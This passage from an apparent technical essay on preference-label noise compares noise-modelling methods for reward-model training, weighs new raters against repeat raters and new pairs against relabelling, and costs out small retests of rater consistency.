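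Framing effects are harder, since everyone may respond to the wording in the same way each time. A noise model can still correct for an influence that someone has recorded and varied. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, which mixes a rater's preference with a tendency to follow irrelevant features such as screen position:

P(A chosen) = s × σ(gap) + (1 − s) × σ(bias)

Here s is the rater's skill, and the bias depends on the recorded features. If researchers randomise which answer appears on the left, the model can separate the effect of position from that of quality. But a rater may have good reasons to value length. The model can estimate how much raters favour long answers, but it can't determine whether length misled them. Ghafouri and colleagues are right that this requires a judgement about what the labels should measure, or an experiment such as giving raters more time to read.

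Simulations also suggest that patterned errors are harder to correct than random ones. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, RW-DPO removed 53% of the extra error caused by random flips, but only 28% when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) simulated flips that favoured shorter answers. When at least 20% of labels were flipped this way, Dr. DPO, a method that models noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates the probability that each pair's label was flipped and reverses the training signal when that probability exceeds 50%. This is useful only if the estimate reflects raters' errors rather than their tastes.

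The case against noise models is weaker where it relies on the PluriHarms data, because the measure Ghafouri and colleagues used there may not reflect inconsistency at all. They also leave open whether filtering or weighting by their measure would improve a reward model. Answering that would require training models with and without the filter and testing both on labels the filter hadn't selected.

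### Another rater or the same one again

An extra label can come from a new rater or from someone who has already judged the item. Which is better depends on whose preference the developer wants to learn. If the target is the average of a whole population, and R raters each answer T times, the error variance is

(stable variance + occasion variance / T) / R

The stable variance measures lasting differences between raters. With both variances at 1:

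| Labels | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One rater, once | 2 |
| One rater, twice | 1.5 |
| Two raters, once each | 1 |
| One rater, four times | 1.25 |
| Two raters, twice each | 0.75 |
| Four raters, once each | 0.5 |

For this purpose, asking a new rater is always at least as good as asking the same rater again, because a new rater's answer helps average out both the differences between raters and the inconsistency within each rater. Unlimited answers from one person would only match one answer from each of two people.

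The difference between asking the same rater again and asking a new one is smaller when occasion noise dominates. In the two-week retest of text labels, occasion noise made up about 77% of the variance. A second label from the same rater would reduce the error variance there by 39%, compared with 50% for a label from a new rater.

If the target is one person's preference, averaging two answers from that person halves the error variance, from 1 to 0.5. Averaging one answer from that person with one from another rater leaves the expected squared error at 1, because the difference in taste offsets the reduction in noise. Giving the other rater a quarter of the weight lowers the error to 0.75, which is still worse than asking the same person again. A personal assistant should therefore learn mainly from repeated feedback from its user, and use other people's answers as a rough guide when the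 user has given little feedback.

In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of a guess from someone else, and a second guess three weeks later gave about a third.

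In the formula, asking the same person again gives a fraction of the benefit of asking someone new, and that fraction equals occasion noise's share of the variance. The result after three weeks therefore implies a share of about one third. The benefit from an immediate second guess was much smaller, which suggests that people were repeating themselves or reusing the same reasoning. The questions had correct answers, so the exact fractions may not apply to preferences, but waiting before asking again probably helps there too.

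### New items or old ones

Developers can also use an extra label on an item that nobody has judged. Suppose they want to estimate how strongly raters prefer clear answers to rambling ones. The preference has a variance of 0.25 across pairs, and each label comes from a different rater and adds noise with a variance of 1. With N pairs and R labels per pair, the error variance is (0.25 + 1/R)/N.

If new pairs cost nothing to produce, 1,000 labels on 1,000 pairs give an error variance of 0.00125, and two labels on each of 500 pairs give 0.0015. New pairs are better because they reduce the error from differences between pairs as well as from label noise. If producing a pair costs as much as labelling it, the same budget buys one label on each of 500 pairs, with an error variance of 0.0025, or two labels on each of 333, with 0.00225. Relabelling is then slightly better.

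Experiments with classification support the same conclusion. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) added simulated errors to standard datasets and found that relabelling could help when labels were noisy, especially when obtaining new items was expensive. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2018) found that labelling more examples once was better than labelling fewer repeatedly, provided the workers were accurate enough.

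Chatbot answers cost little to generate, so labelling new pairs is usually better than relabelling old ones when training a reward model. Aouad and colleagues found that more comparisons kept improving the results even with a third of their simulated labels changed, though they didn't compare this with relabelling. Relabelling is more useful for test sets, which are much smaller, because without repeat labels a developer can't tell whether an apparent mistake is the model's or the raters'.

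### Running a small retest

A labelling project can retest its raters with little extra work. For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in a different session. For important datasets, they suggest repeating 20% to 30% after one or two weeks. If the project lasts long enough, the longer interval is worth using for small retests too, because raters can easily remember a pair they saw 20 items ago.

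Developers should choose the repeats at random before seeing any answers, hide the earlier answers, and swap the two sides in half of the repeats. They can use both the first and second labels in training, so the repeat labels aren't wasted.

A project in which 40 raters each label 250 pairs has 10,000 labels. Repeating 20 pairs per rater adds 800 labels, or 8%. At the 50 cents per label that Ghafouri and colleagues assume, the repeats add $400 to a cost of $5,000. If 75% of the repeat choices match the originals, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more if raters differ in consistency. The flip rate would be roughly 13% to 17% if all pairs were equally hard, and could be as high as 28% if they weren't.

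Ghafouri and colleagues say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one rater's consistency reliably, but this is optimistic. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for a single rater is about 19 points. If the developer flagged anyone who repeated 12 or fewer of their 20 choices, this would catch 87% of raters who choose at random, but also 10% of raters whose true agreement is 75%, or about four of the 40. Giving flagged raters another 40 repeats would be better than dismissing them immediately.

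The developer could check whether the inconsistency is spread evenly by collecting two more answers on 100 of the repeated pairs, which would give four answers per pair. With 75% agreement, about 9 of the 100 pairs would split two against two if all pairs were equally hard. About 19 would split that way if raters were certain about half of the pairs and guessing on the rest.
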